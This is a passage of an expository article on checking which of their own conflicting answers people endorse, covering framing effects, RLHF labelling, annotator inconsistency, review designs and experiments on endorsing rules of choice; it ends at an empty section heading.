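# Endorsement checks on elicited preferences and the regress problem

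## Conflicting answers and the idea of asking people which they endorse

An endorsement check is a question that asks people which of their own answers, or which way of asking, they stand by. It is usually prompted by a contradiction, when someone answers the same question in two forms and gives opposite answers. Psychologists have studied such contradictions for decades. They now matter in practice in artificial intelligence, because developers train chatbots on large numbers of human judgements about which of two replies is better. If those judgements depend on how the developer phrased the question, somebody has to decide which phrasing to rely on, and an obvious candidate is the person who gave the answers.

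### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options differently. The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States faces an unusual disease that will probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people die for certain. Under the other, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that 600 do. The certain programme is the same in both versions, since saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, but only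 22% of the second group chose it. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Each student in that experiment saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, 72% of people take the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 78% take the gamble when they read about deaths. Those shares must overlap by at least 50 percentage points, so at least half of the students would have given contradictory answers if they had judged each version without having seen the other.

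A *wording*, or frame, is one of several ways to ask the same question. A *first-level answer* is a person's answer to a question about the options themselves. Two first-level answers from one person *conflict* when they come from different wordings and cannot both guide the same choice.

Conflicting answers create a problem for the questioner that ordinary uncertainty does not. A health official may want to do what a respondent prefers, but the respondent chooses the certain programme when the outcomes are described as people "saved" and the gamble when they are described as people who "die". The official has to run one of the two programmes, and her choice depends on which wording she treats as the real question, so the preference she acts on is partly her own. More data of the same kind would not help, because a thousand further answers to the "saved" version would only measure more precisely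 what people choose under that wording.

Respondents can sometimes resolve the conflict themselves, when seeing the two descriptions together makes one answer look like a mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, people faced two choices side by side. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. Yet the second pair is better by $10 whatever happens, and when Tversky and Kahneman added up the sums and offered each pair as a single gamble, all 86 respondents chose the better one.

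The disease problem has no such resolution. Tversky and Kahneman grant that people would like their preferences not to depend on the wording, but they think it is not obvious which preference a person should give up. Requiring coherence doesn't settle this, because a person could remove the inconsistency by giving up either one.

### How the labelling question gets into the AI system

The usual method for training chatbots on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines it, people first compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, then learns from these labels to give each output a numerical score, and finally the developer trains the chatbot towards replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The link between labels and scores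 is normally a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here *r* is the score, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Suppose 72% of labellers prefer A to B. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then ln(0.72/0.28), or about +0.94. If a different question about the same pair brings the share down to 22%, the best-fitting gap is about −1.27, and training pushes the chatbot towards B instead of A. The formula has no term for the question the labellers read. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists dependence on context and framing among the features of human preference that this method reduces to one number. A developer cannot simply pool the labels from both questions either, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught reward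 models spurious cues such as text format.

So the wording can matter, but it is less clear whether it matters much in practice, and the most direct experiment is small. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid, loses points for each move, collects coins and earns a large bonus at its destination. The players then compared pairs of short paths. They could judge a path by the points it had earned so far or by how good its decisions were. On the second measure, a path with few points can still do well if it heads sensibly for the destination. Nine people answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

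The question about immediate outcomes raised the labels' agreement with the points-so-far rule to 65.2%, from 54.8% under the neutral question, a statistically significant difference. Under the question about decision-making, labels agreed with the good-decisions rule 68.7% of the time, about the same as the 69.9% under the neutral question. People already leaned towards that rule, which left less room for a shift. In a follow-up with ten people per question and some randomness in the game, neither intended shift was significant, but one question moved people significantly towards a rule it was not meant to favour.

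This is weak evidence. Only about nine people answered each question, and the significance tests treat their roughly 440 labels as independent even though each person supplied about fifty. This makes the results look more certain than they are. Each person also saw only one question, so the experiment, like the disease problem, did not show anyone giving conflicting answers. Finally, people were judging paths on a grid, which are very different from chatbot replies.

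By definition, "better immediate outcomes" and "which do you prefer" seem to be different questions, so different answers to them are no sign of a framing effect. This distinction does not help the developer much, because the reward model is trained on the answers to either question as if they were what people prefer. Outsiders may also be unable to tell how the labels were produced. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) analyse RLHF as a kind of survey and judge current disclosure about it insufficient for a proper evaluation of the resulting systems.

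### Answers made up on the spot

A more radical worry is that many labels do not record a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument using two ideas from older research. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question, months apart, barely correlated. Researchers use the term *non-attitudes* for answers people give when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder condition, in which people construct a preference during the interview from whatever the question brings to mind. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information, because it shows which considerations move the person when they notice them.

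Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, for people who had scored an identical exchange more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person had scored a chatbot's friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

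The 57% figure comes only from inconsistent ratings, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show what share of all labels are non-attitudes. The classification also rests on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases of greetings and small talk were classed as non-attitudes.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, bears more directly on wording. Annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, and three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, at least in the researchers' view. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% of annotators gave ratings that far apart, and the average was 79.6 for one phrasing and 64.7 for the other, which looks like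 an effect of wording. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The differences went in both directions, as one would expect if many annotators were unsure and would also have rated an identical request differently the second time.

To separate these possibilities, we need the *retest flip rate*, which is how often people change their answer when asked the identical question again. This rate would be most useful for PluriHarms, but we can't calculate it there because PluriHarms contains no repeated requests.

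Ghafouri and colleagues consider the simpler explanation that annotators were not paying attention, but answer that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Probably some annotators misread a reply, some are torn between two real considerations, and some have no view, so what a further question could achieve depends on the mix. Those who misread can correct the slip on seeing the reply again, and those who are torn can say which consideration should count for more. Those with no view may just give another answer that reflects no real preference.

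Researchers can respond to unstable labels by discarding them or the people who produce them. In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether such filtering yields a better reward model is an open question. It may also favor severe annotators, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The alternative is to keep the annotators and ask them about their conflicting answers.

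### Three ways to ask

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can travel abroad while her residence permit is up for renewal. Reply A is a confident yes, with a list of documents to carry. Reply B is shorter. It says that the answer depends on the type of permit and tells her to confirm with the immigration office before she books. A developer asks an annotator which reply is more helpful, and the annotator picks A. An hour later, the developer asks him which reply he would rather have relied on, and he picks B.

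He could fairly protest that there is no contradiction here, since a reply can be more helpful to read and worse to rely on. But the developer needs one label for this pair, and both questions were meant to supply it. For that purpose the answers conflict. (The question about reliance resembles a remedy that Tversky and Kahneman themselves suggested, which was to ask "What will I feel then?" in place of "What do I want now?" They thought it could be the more useful guide in hard decisions. It is still one more wording, and somebody has to choose it.)

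The most direct check is for the developer to show him both answers side by side and ask whether he wants to change either. He may settle on A, settle on B, or keep both, which leaves the conflict unresolved. His decision applies only to this pair of replies.

The developer can instead ask him to **endorse a wording** by choosing which of the two questions should decide what the chatbot learns, without necessarily showing him his replies. If he chooses the question about reliance, his earlier answer to it, B, becomes the label, and the developer has a reason to use that question for the next thousand pairs. This is a *meta-question*, meaning a question about one's own answers or about how one should reach them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked something similar of people they had trained to judge paths by a fixed rule, namely how often they agreed with the rule. On a seven-point scale,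 the average was 4.2 for the rule based on points so far and 6.3 for the rule based on the best possible final score. Only ten people rated each rule, and nobody rated both, but the result suggests that people can follow a labelling rule without fully endorsing it.

Or he can state a **meta-preference**, a preference about which of his preferences, or which way of forming them, should count. He might say: "When the reply that impresses me isn't the one I'd rely on, go by the one I'd rely on, unless the stakes are low." Unlike a choice between two sentences, a meta-preference can include exceptions and cover conflicts he hasn't met yet. But it is also the furthest from any actual reply, so he can easily state it without having thought about the cases where he would regret it.

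These checks can disagree. On review, the annotator might choose A because the list of documents is useful, but then say that the question about reliance should decide, which gives B. His endorsements now conflict too, and the developer can ask about that conflict. Each level of checking is a *layer*. Layer 1 checks first-level answers and includes all the questions so far. Layer 2 checks the answers from layer 1, for instance by asking the annotator whether he stands by his review or his choice of question, and each higher layer checks the one below it.

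An endorsement is also an answer to a question, and someone chose the wording of that question too. If the annotator's first answers needed his endorsement before anyone could act on them, that endorsement would seem to need its own endorsement, and so on. The *regress problem* is the worry that no endorsement has authority until another one backs it.

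## Showing people their conflicting answers and letting them revise

The most direct endorsement check shows a person two of their own answers that conflict and lets them change either one. A clumsy question can distort the endorsement, so a careful check has six steps. Researchers ask the question under each wording, with other tasks in between, and repeat some questions in exactly the same words to see how often people change their answers anyway. They then show the conflicting answers together and offer every option, including keeping both. They also invite people to review some answers that already agree. Finally, they ask people why they changed or kept their answers.

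### How much of the conflict is noise

Showing people both wordings from the start is quicker but loses information. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews two experiments in which some people read about lives saved, some about lives lost, and some about both. Among those who read both descriptions, the share who chose the gamble was between the shares in the other two groups. But they did not answer separately under each description, so nobody can tell which of them had a conflict or how they resolved it.

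When people answer questions separately, some also change their answer even though the wording stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, dependants and time on the waiting list. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered 60 such questions per session for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. People chose the same patient at least 99% of the time on the three questions that nearly everyone answered alike, but departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on the three that divided participants.

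These percentages measure how often people depart from their usual choice, while a retest flip rate measures how often two answers to the same question disagree. Someone who chooses one patient eight times out of ten departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of their answers disagree, a flip rate of 36%. For the least stable kidney question, the same conversion gives a flip rate of roughly 20%, after allowing for the wide differences between participants. If a researcher asked that question in two wordings and 20% of people contradicted themselves, that would not be evidence that the wording mattered.

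Haste does not seem to cause the conflicting answers. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, against 6 for the others), and their choices were less stable when the two patients came out nearly equal on the features they seemed to care about. A confirmation step did not catch the conflicts. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and offered a button to go back, which people used less than 2% of the time. Apparently they saw nothing wrong with either answer when they gave it, so a review has to show them the contrary answer too.

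Suppose, then, that 24% of annotators change their answer between two wordings, and 15% change it when they get the same wording twice. The difference of about 9 points is the extra disagreement that comes from the wording. It slightly understates how many people have a real conflict, because noise can also hide one: someone who prefers A under one wording and B under the other may slip on one of them and look consistent. Let *f* be the flip rate across wordings, *r* the retest flip rate and *c* the share of people with a real conflict. If everyone is equally noisy under both wordings, then

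$$f = c(1 - r) + (1 - c)\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{f - r}{1 - 2r}$$

The first term counts people whose answers reveal a real conflict, and the second counts people whose answers differ by chance. In the example, *c* is 0.09/0.70, or about 13%. Even on this more generous estimate, over half of the annotators who gave different answers did so by chance. The developer can't tell which ones, so she has to bring back everyone who gave different answers, but she shouldn't expect every pair of answers to reflect a conflict of values. She should also leave the same interval between identical questions as between the two wordings, because a longer gap gives people more time to forget or change their minds.

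### The review screen

The most useful model for such a review is a study by Benjamin and colleagues of 596 students at Cornell University. The students imagined investing for retirement, and all of their choices came from one decision tree. At age 35, they could choose a safe investment or a risky one. The risky investment led with equal probability to one of two further choices at age 50, each again between a safe and a risky option. The students made 37 choices on 36 screens in seven frames. Some frames showed a single later choice by itself, some showed the whole tree, and others showed a pair of complete plans. In the first session, students also took psychological tests between the choices.

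The researchers arranged the frames so that each differed from the next in one respect that the standard theory of rational choice treats as irrelevant. For example, one frame showed a plan as two gambles in a row, each with 50% chances. The next showed the same plan as a single gamble, with the 25% chances already worked out. In one such comparison, 25% of students chose a particular option in the first form and 43% chose it in the second. The theory requires the same answer to both forms. This rule is one of its *axioms*, the basic principles from which the rest follows. Students who know no economics find some of the standard axioms hard to grasp, so the researchers broke them into simpler rules that a student could accept or reject by comparing two screens. The researchers therefore didn't have to explain the rules, and explaining them could easily have sounded like advocacy.

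The review came after all the first-level answers. At the top of the screen, students read "In one question you chose" one option over another, "but in another question you chose" the reverse. The screens then followed this sequence:

| Step | What the student saw | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both earlier choices, and a question about whether the situations are "different enough that it makes sense to have different choices" | "It makes sense to have different choices" led to step 4, and "It makes sense to have the same choice" led to step 2 |
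| 2 | "Which better represents your preference", with four answers: the first option, the second option, a change of mind that keeps both choices, or a change of mind that reverses both | Keeping both choices led to step 4, and any other answer led to step 3 |
| 3 | A picture of the new choices, and "Is this what you wanted your choices to be changed to?" | No led back to step 2, and yes led to step 5 |
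| 4 | "Why do you want to make different choices in these two situations?" | End of the review |
| 5 | "Why did you want to change your choices as you did?" | End of the review |

(The paper's introduction swaps the two answers in step 1. The sequence here comes from its detailed description of the design.)

A student could keep both answers at step 1 and again at step 2. Without that option, anyone who reached the end would have become consistent whether they wanted to or not. Some students' choices formed a cycle, such as preferring one plan to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. These students could rank the plans or tick a box marked "I do not want to rank these options!" They revised 72.9% of these cycles.

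Benjamin and colleagues later saw flaws in their screens. The word "but" suggests that the student has made an error, so they recommend "and" instead. The options also kept the same letters from one frame to the next, so students may have inferred that they should pick matching letters.

The same sequence would work for the annotator who found reply A more helpful but would rather have relied on reply B. The developer would state both answers, joined by "and", and ask whether the two questions differ enough to justify different answers.

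### Placebo reviews

People may change an answer simply because they were invited to reconsider it. To measure this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to review a random quarter of the pairs in which their answers already agreed. In the first round of review, students saw about ten of these placebo reviews and about ten real inconsistencies, usually mixed together. The placebo screens differed only in the opening line, where students read that they had made the same choice in both questions.

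The clearest figures come from the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised inconsistent pairs towards consistency 46.0% of the time and changed placebo pairs 1.9% of the time. Both figures pool every round of review in both sessions, so they shouldn't be taken as the rates for a single first review.

The low placebo rate is good evidence that students did not change their answers just because someone asked. It does not show that their answers were stable, because the placebo screen reminded them of what they had chosen. The second session is closer to a retest because some students happened to face the same sums of money again. Their initial answers differed from those in the first session 27.5% of the time, whereas 22.4% of the possible comparisons across frames were inconsistent at the start of the study. The weeks between sessions and the earlier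 reviews make the 27.5% figure a poor estimate of noise within one session, but it suggests that many of the "inconsistencies" would have appeared without a change of frame. The study would have been stronger if students had answered a few identical questions twice in the same sitting.

Placebo reviews also do little to rule out pressure to appear consistent. A student who feels that pressure will change a conflicting pair and leave a consistent pair alone, which would produce the same gap between 46.0% and 1.9%. Benjamin and colleagues propose two tougher placebos. One gives the same label to options that differ, to see whether people "correct" answers that had no need to match. The other asks people whether they want to change a revised answer back to the original. A developer could easily add the second to a labelling task, and if annotators often changed their answers back, the developer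 would know that the first revision meant little.

The retirement study does not support skipping reviews and trusting people's answers to the clearest wording instead. The researchers looked for a frame in which people's initial answers came close to their revised ones, and found none. Students did not even tend to revise towards the answers they had given in the simpler frames.

### Reasons for changing or keeping an answer

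The request for reasons belongs at the end because it can change the answers. Benjamin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing between programmes framed as lives saved or lives lost. This removed the effect of the wording in one experiment and reduced it in three others. But writing out reasons is known to make people worse at some tasks, including judgements that rest on feeling.

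After revising a pair of answers, students in the retirement study picked their reasons from a list. In 45.7% of responses, they said that their first choice had been a mistake. In 38.4%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted, and in 9.4%, that some options were equally good. Benjamin and colleagues count the first two reasons as support for the rule that the answers should match. The second could also describe a preference that the student built during the study, like the constructed preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues found among chatbot ratings. If so, the revised answer may be more considered than the old one, but it doesn't reveal a preference the student already had.

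In 56.8% of the responses where students kept different answers, they said that the two situations were different enough to deserve different choices. The researchers had assumed that the two frames presented the same choice, but these students thought they were facing two separate choices, so they had no conflict to settle. Such pairs made up roughly three in ten of all the pairs that the study flagged as inconsistent, and it would be wrong to count them as failures of the review.

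A developer who gets this response from annotators should stop treating her two questions as interchangeable. If she still needs one label for each pair of replies, she has to decide which question matches the chatbot's job. Pressing annotators to reconcile two answers they see no reason to reconcile would only produce labels they don't believe in.

In a further 24.9% of responses, students said some options were equally good; in 6.2%, that they did not know which they preferred; and in 3.8%, that they did not know or felt confused. An AI developer could record the first group as ties and the other two as having no preference, since forcing any of these responses into a choice of A or B would put noise back into the data.

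These figures should be read with some caution because the most popular reason nearly repeats the answer that led to it. A student who had just said that the situations were different enough for different choices could hardly tick any other reason without seeming muddled. Free-text reasons avoid this problem but take time. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowd workers judged the fairness of short texts and explained how their own background had shaped each judgement. This took 32 minutes on average, including an introduction, for only two rounds of labelling. Explaining their judgements also led some workers to change their view, so even asking for an explanation can act as a further round of review.

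Stated reasons also did not single out the one rule that students persistently broke. The paper's introduction calls this rule "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", but its results section calls it "Irrelevance of Counterfactual Choices". The results table supports the second name. By the end of the second session, violations of the background rule had fallen from 12.9% to 3.8%, while violations of the rule about counterfactual choices had barely changed, from 13.9% to 14.2%. Under this second rule, a person's choices at age 50 should be the same whether they consider those choices alone or as part of a whole plan that includes deciding whether to turn down the safe investment at 35.

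Breaking this rule isn't obviously irrational, since someone who has given up a sure income may feel differently about later gains and losses. Benjamin and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that giving up the sure income makes people bolder, but found about as many shifts towards caution as towards boldness. When students kept answers that broke the rule, they said that the situations differed in 55.9% of their responses, close to the 56.8% for all rules together. Only the separate violation rates showed that this rule was unusual. A developer should therefore report revisions for each pair of wordings, because an overall average could hide a pair that annotators consistently refuse to treat as equivalent.

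### Reviews with less prompting

Some experiments let people revise their choices without pointing out any contradiction. For example, in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, Breig and Feldman (2024) studied how much of the randomness in people's repeated choices comes from mistakes. Participants faced the same 25 risky choices twice in a row and could then revise some of them. Benjamin and colleagues, summarising the 2021 draft, report that revision raised an index of consistency with the standard theory from 0.676 to 0.761, closing about a quarter of the gap to the maximum of 1. This probably understates the benefit, because participants could revise only some of their choices.

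This design puts less pressure on people to look consistent than the retirement study does, because nobody tells them that two answers clash, but this also means they may not notice the clash. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that experiments of this kind plausibly set a lower bound on how far people would accept the theory's rules after more thorough deliberation.

Revision also avoids a weakness of plain repetition. When people face the same risky choice twice for real money, they may deliberately choose differently the second time to spread their risk. A researcher who treats every change as noise may therefore overestimate how noisy the answers are. Revision largely removes this motive because the revised choice replaces the original.

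Even a little more time to answer can help. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) studied the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option after someone adds a similar but clearly worse one to the menu. Participants made a quick first choice and could then revise it. As they revised, the effect fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in the other. It stayed large only when the two main options were equally valuable. This fits the kidney study, where answers were least consistent when the patients came out nearly equal. Review seems to help people whose hasty answer missed a preference they have, but there is less reason to expect it to help people who are close to indifferent.

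### Reviewing a whole ranking at once

Health economists use a different kind of review when they put numbers on states of health. In studies for the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions, respondents say how many years in full health would be worth the same as a given number of years in poor health. This method is called time trade-off. After respondents have done this for a series of health states, the *feedback module* shows them the states in the order their answers imply. According to OHE, a health economics research organisation, they can then flag any valuations they are dissatisfied with on reflection.

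*Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module* reports the effect on 404 respondents in the Netherlands and 403 in Hong Kong. The share who gave inconsistent answers, such as valuing a state above one that is plainly better, fell from 17.8% to 10.6% in the Netherlands and from 31.8% to 22.3% in Hong Kong. So about 60% of the inconsistent respondents in the Netherlands and 70% of those in Hong Kong remained inconsistent.

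Part of the improvement is automatic, because respondents remove the answers they reject without replacing them, and removing an answer can never create a new contradiction. Even people who flagged answers at random would have lowered the rate somewhat. To show that respondents recognise their own errors, the researchers would need to compare the effect of removing the flagged answers with that of removing an equal number at random.

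One misplaced answer can clash with several others, and a ranking shows all of those clashes together, which the pairwise screens in the retirement study don't. The ranking would also suit annotators who score chatbot replies on a scale. The developer could ask them to rescore any flagged reply, and she would learn more from the new score than from a missing one.

### Reflective dialogue with a language model

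The most elaborate approach turns the review into a conversation. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 participants watched an agent collect apples in a small grid world and judged whether it behaved respectfully towards other agents. Each participant explained their judgements on a varied set of examples. The language model GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider. Participants who changed their minds could judge the examples again. Finally, the system asked about the new example on which its prediction was least certain.

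The reward model was the language model itself, prompted with the whole conversation. Blair and colleagues compared it with a version that had participants' judgements and explanations but no reflective dialogue. The dialogue raised accuracy on new examples from 59% to 68%, giving equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. That result is less certain because the sample was tiny and the p-value was .05.

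The extra accuracy takes more time. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average in the first study and over 18 in the second. In the driving study, labelling 50 examples without explanation took 12 minutes, or about seven minutes for 30 labels. Small neural networks trained on 30 such labels per person reached 79% accuracy, compared with 65% from dialogue. In the apple study, networks with 30 labels per person reached only 59%, so the dialogue was the better use of a participant's time. Participants in the apple study also disagreed more with one another about the right labels. Dialogue may be most useful when a value is personal and hard to define, though two small studies are not enough to establish that.

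It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from people reconsidering. Only seven of the 21 participants in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back to revise their judgements. The others may have helped the system only by giving it more text about what they wanted. Participants also labelled the test examples after the conversation, so their labels could reflect ideas the system gave them. In interviews, several described rethinking what respect meant after seeing its suggestions. If they adopted a suggested feature and then labelled accordingly, a model given the conversation would predict those labels better, even if the system had changed their standard rather than discovered it. A fairer test would collect labels before and after the conversation, and give a random half of the participants a conversation of the same length in which the system makes no suggestions.

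## Asking which wording or rule people stand by

A review settles one pair of answers at a time. A developer with a hundred thousand comparisons can't send every conflict back to its annotator, and she learns little from the reviews she does run about replies nobody has labelled yet. She can cover more cases by asking the annotator which wording or rule behind his answers he endorses. His choice also applies to future pairs, but he has to make it without seeing them.

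### From choosing a wording to handing over the choice

When the developer asks the annotator which of her two questions should decide the label, he can answer in seconds. But she learns only which question he thinks is better. He may think both are poor, or he may prefer the reliance question for immigration advice and the helpfulness question for recipes.

She can also state a general rule, such as "The reply I would rather rely on should count as the better one," and ask whether he agrees with it. If he rates his agreement on a scale, she learns how strongly he holds the rule. But he gives up nothing by agreeing, and people readily agree with a sensible-sounding sentence.

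Or she can offer to let the rule choose for him. He then has to decide whether he trusts the rule more than his own judgement in a case he hasn't seen, and he has to accept what it chooses. This is the most demanding of the three questions, and the only one where she can put money at stake.

Researchers have asked people about rules of choice since the 1960s. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave people decisions designed to make them break the basic rules of the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. He then discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Someone who changes an answer in such a conversation may be deferring to an expert, and the conversation covers only the decision at hand. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson asked people to read the rules themselves as written sentences and rate them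 from zero to ten, but did not ask them to compare those ratings with their own choices.

### Whether two wordings deserve the same answer

Before asking which wording's answer should count, a researcher should find out whether people think the two wordings call for the same answer. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, asked 31 psychology students this question. The students first answered nine pairs of problems, with the two versions of each pair kept apart. Then they saw both versions together and said whether the two situations "should be treated the same way or differently".

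The disease problem was one of the pairs. 65% of the students answered its two versions differently, but only 10% said that the versions should be treated differently. Frisch calls this a true framing effect, because people reject the difference in their own answers. In another pair, the student develops a painful tennis elbow and estimates how often they will play over the next six months. In one version they have just paid $300 to join a club, and in the other they have paid nothing. 77% gave different estimates, and 73% said that the situations should be treated differently. Economists regard the $300 as a sunk cost that should not matter, but most of the students thought it should. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect, since the researcher sees two descriptions of one problem and the respondents see two problems. (These figures come from her table. Her text gives 80% for the tennis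 problem, and it also disagrees with the table about a problem on the price of beer.)

The sample is small, and Frisch compared the totals for each problem without checking whether the students who answered differently were the ones who thought they should. Some of the differences are probably noise. In a pair about paying for petrol by cash or card, the average answers barely differed and nobody thought the versions should be treated differently, yet 23% of students answered them differently. Most answers were ratings from 1 to 10, where people can easily shift by a point without meaning anything by it.

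Even a clear response to Frisch's question doesn't settle which of the two conflicting answers should be dropped, a difficulty Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed. Frisch ends by asking which way of looking at such a problem is right, and leaves that to future research. If an annotator agrees that his answers should be the same under both wordings, the developer still has to ask him which wording to follow.

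### Paying people to choose a rule

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports the most thorough experiment on endorsing rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know whether people who break the axioms of rational choice do so on purpose. They define a mistake as a violation that the person would not maintain after understanding the axiom and what it implies for their choices. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow, gave them choices in which they were likely to break those rules, and then showed them where their choices and rules conflicted.

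The choices were between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, but everyday examples are enough to explain the six axioms:

| Axiom | Plain example | Chose the axiom | Chose its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order stochastic dominance | Take a 60% chance of $10 over a 50% chance of $10 | 90% | 9% |
| Consistency | If you pick tea over coffee once, pick tea over coffee every time | 85% | 5% |
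| Transitivity | If you pick tea over coffee and coffee over juice, pick tea over juice | 83% | 11% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick soup from a menu of soup, pasta and salad, pick soup when the salad is gone | 83% | 12% |
| Independence | If you prefer a concert ticket to a theatre ticket, prefer a coin toss for "concert or book" to one for "theatre or book" | 83% | 14% |
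| Branch independence | If you prefer the toss for "concert or book" to the toss for "theatre or book", keep that preference when an umbrella replaces the book in both | 82% | 15% |

Participants saw each rule as a diagram, with coloured circles for unknown lotteries and a written description underneath. They had to wait at least 30 seconds before deciding whether to have the rule determine their choice or to choose for themselves. At the end, the researchers drew one decision at random and paid it out. If they drew the transitivity rule, the participant chose between lotteries A and B, then between B and C. If she picked A and then B, and had accepted the rule, she received A over C without being asked. If she had declined the rule, she chose between A and C herself.

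Under this incentive, someone who doesn't mind making decisions should accept a rule only if they want to follow it in every possible case, because they don't know which lotteries it will apply to. But people who find choosing tiresome may accept a rule they consider mostly right, and people who expect to follow a rule anyway lose nothing by declining it. To address the second problem, Nielsen and Rehbeck ran another version in which choosing for oneself cost $1. Participants accepted rules slightly more often, and the main results held.

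The opposite rules address the first problem and the worry that people accept whatever an experimenter offers. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Each opposite looked much like the real axiom on screen and carried the same incentive, and six meaningless rules made the pairing harder to notice. If people had accepted rules out of laziness or politeness, they would have accepted the opposites too. On average, they accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%. Later experiments have found lower endorsement, so the 85% rate does not hold generally, but the gap shows that these participants could distinguish the axioms from their opposites.

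A developer could adapt the design by using replies instead of lotteries. She could ask an annotator to bring a question he wants answered, show him the opening lines of two replies, and ask which he would rather rely on. If he had already accepted the rule that he should get the reply he would rather rely on, he would receive that reply in full. If he had declined the rule, he would choose separately which reply to receive. She should also offer him the opposite rule, which gives him the reply he would rather not rely on, because anyone who accepts it has probably misunderstood the task.

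### Endorsing a rule and following it

In the second part, participants faced 33 choices based on earlier experiments and picked to provoke as many violations as possible. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, and people who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Nielsen and Rehbeck later tested the independence axiom online with 500 people and found violation rates of 42% among those who accepted it and 39% among those who declined. Wanting to follow a rule did not make people more likely to follow it in either sample.

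In one question about dominance, most people broke a rule they had accepted. Option A offered a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75. Option B offered a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75. The dominance rule favors B, which gives at least as good a chance as A of winning any given amount or more. Yet 59 of the roughly 99 people who had accepted the rule chose A without seeing that the rule applied, perhaps because B lists two small prizes and A only one.

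Other violations look more like noise. Violations of the consistency axiom directly measure how often people change their answer when a question is repeated. Among the people who had accepted this axiom, about 20% changed their answer to one repeated question and 35% to the other. These rates are probably higher than usual because both questions offered lotteries of nearly equal appeal. Still, no more than about 20% of those who had accepted the axiom about irrelevant alternatives broke it on any of its four questions. Some of them may have done so only because they would have answered any close question differently the second time.

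A developer shouldn't assume that annotators follow the rules they endorse when they label. An annotator may sincerely want to judge replies by reliance and still favour the longer, more confident reply in a third of cases. The developer also shouldn't infer from those labels that the annotator rejects the rule.

### How people settled the conflict

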